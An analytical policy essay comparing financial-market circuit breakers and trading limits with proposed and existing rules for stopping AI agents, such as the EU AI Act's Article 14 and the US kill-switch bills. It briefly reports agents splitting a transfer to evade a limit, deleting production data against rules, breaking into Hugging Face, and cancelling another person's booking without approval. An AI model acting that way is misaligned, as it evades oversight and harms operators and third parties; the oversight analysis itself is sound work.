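China's second halt on 7 January fits this account well but doesn't prove it. Investors also had bad news to react to, including a fall in the official value of the yuan, and orders had built up during the pause. The price might have dropped just as quickly with no second threshold ahead.

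Studies with more data disagree about whether price limits pull prices toward them. A 2003 paper by Cho, Russell and colleagues examined the Taiwan Stock Exchange, where a share's price may move only so far in a day. Prices sped up as they approached the upper limit, but the evidence for the lower limit was weak. This supports some kind of magnet effect, but offers little support for the idea of a rush to sell. A 1997 study of US Treasury bond futures by Marcelle Arak and Richard Cook found no such effect.

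The US market-wide breaker provided another test in March 2020, when it tripped at the 7% threshold on four days. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. The exchanges were reviewing their own rule, and four halts are a small sample, but the market did not fall as far as 13% after reopening on any of the four days.

The magnet effect is probably real in some markets, and its strength depends heavily on how the halts are designed. It should be strongest when the next threshold is close and a halt lasts all day, as in China, and weak when the threshold is far off and trading resumes after 15 minutes.

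AI agents can change their behavior in response to a threshold they know about. One agent split a $2,000 transfer to stay within its limit. Rule 15c3-5 addresses this problem in trading by applying limits to totals as well as to single orders.

### The EU's stop button

The EU's AI Act regulates high-risk AI systems, which include software for screening job applicants, assessing people's credit and running critical infrastructure. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

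Reaching a "safe state" requires more than cutting off a model's output. A factory robot may be safe once it stands still, but if an agent stops after marking an invoice as paid and before sending the money, the books are wrong. A fair reading is that a developer has to decide in advance what a safe state is and make sure the system can reach it from any point in a task. For a saga, that could mean running the compensations, or finishing the remaining steps if the pivot has passed. But the Act doesn't define the term, and a company could argue that an agent is safe as soon as it can't take any further action.

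Article 14 also requires that the overseer be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output. That helps when the output is a recommendation, such as to reject a loan application. It is less clear what reversing the output would mean when it was a tool call that has already changed another company's records.

The EU AI Act sets no threshold at which someone must stop the system. Under Article 26, an organisation that has reason to think its use of the system presents a risk must suspend that use. Article 9 requires providers to test a system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand. The provider chooses these thresholds, much as a broker chooses its capital limits, but the article does not require the system to stop when it crosses one in use.

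These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts, the new date is 2 August 2028. Many agents will fall outside Article 14 even then. Paying suppliers' bills isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 would probably never cover the $4,800 payment.

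### The American bills

In the US, no federal law yet requires AI developers to be able to shut down their systems. The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the House on 23 July. It would make the Department of Homeland Security write rules requiring large AI companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

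Most of the numbers in the bill determine who is covered and when the government may step in. A system counts if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million. The company must offer it to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Harm counts as an incident if unintended conduct by the system kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.

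An incident can also qualify without reaching either figure. The definition includes interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding an action from a monitor, and any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. One example in the bill is behaviour contrary to an operator's instructions in a high-stakes context. Read broadly, that could include the agent that deleted PocketOS's production volume against written rules, although the damage was far below $100 million. A company would have to report every qualifying incident within 15 days, so the department might receive many reports about deleted files if it adopted the broad reading.

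If the department determined that an incident had occurred, it could, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, order the company to take proportionate action, up to a complete shutdown. The company would then have to preserve the model and its records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied, all "as soon as practicable". It could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day.

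The bill's halt is poorly suited to stopping harm early because an incident must already have occurred. Knight's orders would have finished long before two departments and an intelligence director had consulted one another. For cases where there is credible evidence of a risk, the bill tells the department to consider milder measures, such as slowing the system down, disabling one capability or moving work to a backup. The company would apply these itself, so they could take effect sooner, though how much sooner would depend on rules that nobody has written.

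A complete shutdown would also stop every customer's agent at whatever step it had reached. The bill requires the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, but it doesn't require anyone to finish or undo the interrupted work. Keeping the records would at least help customers find out which calls had gone through.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out another gap in the bill, which might not have applied to the event that prompted it. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. A covered incident has to happen outside structured testing, and the bill covers systems that a company offers to others, but the Hugging Face breach began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the bill also would not affect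 open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves.

On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it isn't, it will have to be reintroduced in the next Congress, perhaps with better prospects. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that House Democrats have elected Lieu to a leadership post and that Democrats will control both chambers. They add that the shape of any AI law is still unclear and that states may move faster.

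A simpler proposal in the Senate, from Republican John Kennedy, would require any company that sells an advanced model in the US to give it a kill switch, which the company and not the government would operate. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a faster procedure that a single senator can block. Rand Paul, also a Republican, blocked it. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul objected that an open-ended mandate could cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into drug-prescription analysis. He offered a committee to study the risks instead, which Kennedy refused as a further delay. The Senate could still take up the bill through its ordinary procedure.

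Few senators expected quick action. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the Democrat Mark Warner as saying that Congress never does anything until it has "a holy heck moment". The history of trading rules may support his point, since the SEC adopted its market access rule six months after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes.

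The Frontier Act, another House proposal, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The secretary could act on a risk alone, whereas the Kill Switch Act's emergency power requires an incident to have already occurred. The Stop Rogue AI Act, also a House proposal, is the only one of these proposals aimed specifically at agents. Its sponsors announced it in September, and it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines on finding agents, checking who built them and monitoring what they do.

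### Official guidance on agents

Government security agencies have moved faster than legislators, but their advice isn't binding on companies. On 20 August 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice after several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC advises organisations to start by deciding how much autonomy a system needs and what could go wrong. The NCSC is still working on formal guidance to replace the interim advice.

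The NCSC advises that an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately once somebody detects or reports an incident, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. It also recommends running every agent in a sandbox that controls what it can contact, and making it easy for outsiders to recognise where the agent's activity comes from. Being able to trace the activity helps with stopping an agent because the first person to notice a problem may work for the company receiving its requests. Railway, for instance, had no way to tell that an agent had sent PocketOS's deletion request.

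Guidance published in May by six agencies from the US, the UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand gives more attention to undoing an agent's actions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) tells organisations to work out in advance how an agent could fail, and to consider whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all. Until testing methods mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency (quoted in the newsletter TinyFish).

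A small incident in August shows why reversibility belongs in the advice. An AI assistant in Australia booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list to do so. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) notes that the user hadn't explicitly approved this and that the agent couldn't reverse it. Stopping the agent afterwards would not have restored the customer's place, so someone at the gym presumably had to do that.

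### A threshold, a deadline or a duty to undo

The table compares these rules. In the second column, "firm sets it" means the rule requires a limit but leaves the number to the company.

| Rule | Threshold for stopping | Time limit | Undoing effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| US market access rule | Yes; firm sets it | Must block the order before it enters the market | No duty |
| EU RTS 6 | Yes; firm sets it | Alert within 5 seconds; cancel orders "immediately" | Unexecuted orders only |
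| US price bands | Yes; normally 5% for the most traded securities | Pause after 15 seconds at the edge of the band | No duty |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | None | None | Halt in a "safe state"; overseer can reverse an output |
| AI Kill Switch Act (not passed) | Only for when the government may step in | Report in 15 days; none in seconds or minutes for the stop | No duty |
| AI Emergency Button Act (not passed) | None reported | None reported | None reported |
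| NCSC advice (not binding) | None reported | "Immediately" | None reported |
| Six-agency guidance (not binding) | None reported | None reported | Recommends reversibility |

The trading rules require a machine to stop itself at a numerical limit, while the AI rules mostly require that a person be able to stop the machine and don't specify when that person should do it. Knight could have met a requirement like the one in the AI rules, because it was able to disconnect its router all along and eventually did.

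None of the rules requires a full abort, meaning the removal of every effect. Trading rules omit this duty deliberately because investors need to know that a completed trade will stand. For AI agents, a general duty would be impossible to meet because some effects cannot be undone, such as someone having read an email. A narrower duty could require a company to list the effects its agent can cause and record which of them it can undo, how quickly, and with whose help. Such a list would have helped PocketOS, where nobody knew that Railway held a spare copy of the data.

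### Should AI law name a number?

The Knight case is the best argument for numerical thresholds. Senior staff could see the position growing from the opening of the market, yet the orders continued for 45 minutes. A person who can stop a system may hesitate, misread the problem or try to repair it first, but software that compares a total with a limit does not. A number also makes a duty easier to enforce. The SEC could show that Knight had a $2 million limit on an account and that nothing happened when the account passed it. Showing that a company's staff should have pressed a stop button ten minutes earlier is much harder.

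Supporters of the Kill Switch Act make a weaker claim, that the ability to stop a model has to come first. One supporter, quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, argues that no law currently guarantees that developers can shut down a model that malfunctions or gets out of control. This limited point is reasonable, since a threshold is useless if the stop doesn't work, as happened when OpenAI's automatic stop failed in September.

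The main argument against numeric thresholds in AI law is that AI has no common unit of risk. A dollar of exposure means the same at every broker, but a risk score of 0.6 from one guard isn't comparable to 0.6 from another. Even a single guard's score changes meaning when the tasks change, as DreamGuard's did. A law that required agents to stop at a given score would affect companies very differently, and developers could comply by rescaling the score.

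Regulators may not be able to say which actions are safe enough to exempt. The NCSC has outlined a way to estimate the risk of an automated defensive action. But Dave Chismon, one of the agency's technology chiefs, thinks proving that a "low risk" action really is low risk needs more research, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*.

A number in a statute is also harder to correct than one set by a regulator or an exchange. China's regulator could drop its circuit breaker in an evening, and the US exchanges adjusted their price bands over several years without a new law. The Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security update the definitions of covered companies and covered systems every year, but not the definition of an incident, so Congress would have to change the $100 million damage threshold if it turned out to be wrong.

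The House bill's revenue and computing thresholds partly address Paul's objection about scope, because they would exclude a small firm that makes prescription software. But if that software ran on a covered model, shutting down the model would stop the software too, so doctors could still lose the tool even if it had no kill switch of its own.

Rule 15c3-5 avoids most of these problems and seems the best model to copy. A similar law for AI agents would require a company to set its own limits on things that software can count, such as money sent, records deleted or messages posted, and to automatically block actions that would exceed them. The company would also have to keep a written record of the limits and have a senior person certify them. A regulator could check all of this without agreeing with the company about what counts as risky. Companies might set their limits too high, but they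 would have to defend those limits after an accident.

A deadline for stopping would be even easier to put in law, because time is measured the same way for every system. The right deadline depends on how fast the agent can do harm. At Knight's average pace, a 35-second stop like that of OpenAI's Control Room would still have let through about $86 million of unwanted positions. For an agent that pays ten invoices a day, stopping within an hour might be enough.

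Limits on the number or size of actions would miss harm from a single action that looks ordinary. A cap on deleted records could have stopped the agent at Replit, and a cap on the number of payments could stop an agent caught in a loop. But $4,800 is a normal amount for a supplier's bill, so no sensible limit on size would stop that payment. Only a check on the changed account number would stop it, and neither the trading rules nor the AI proposals require one.
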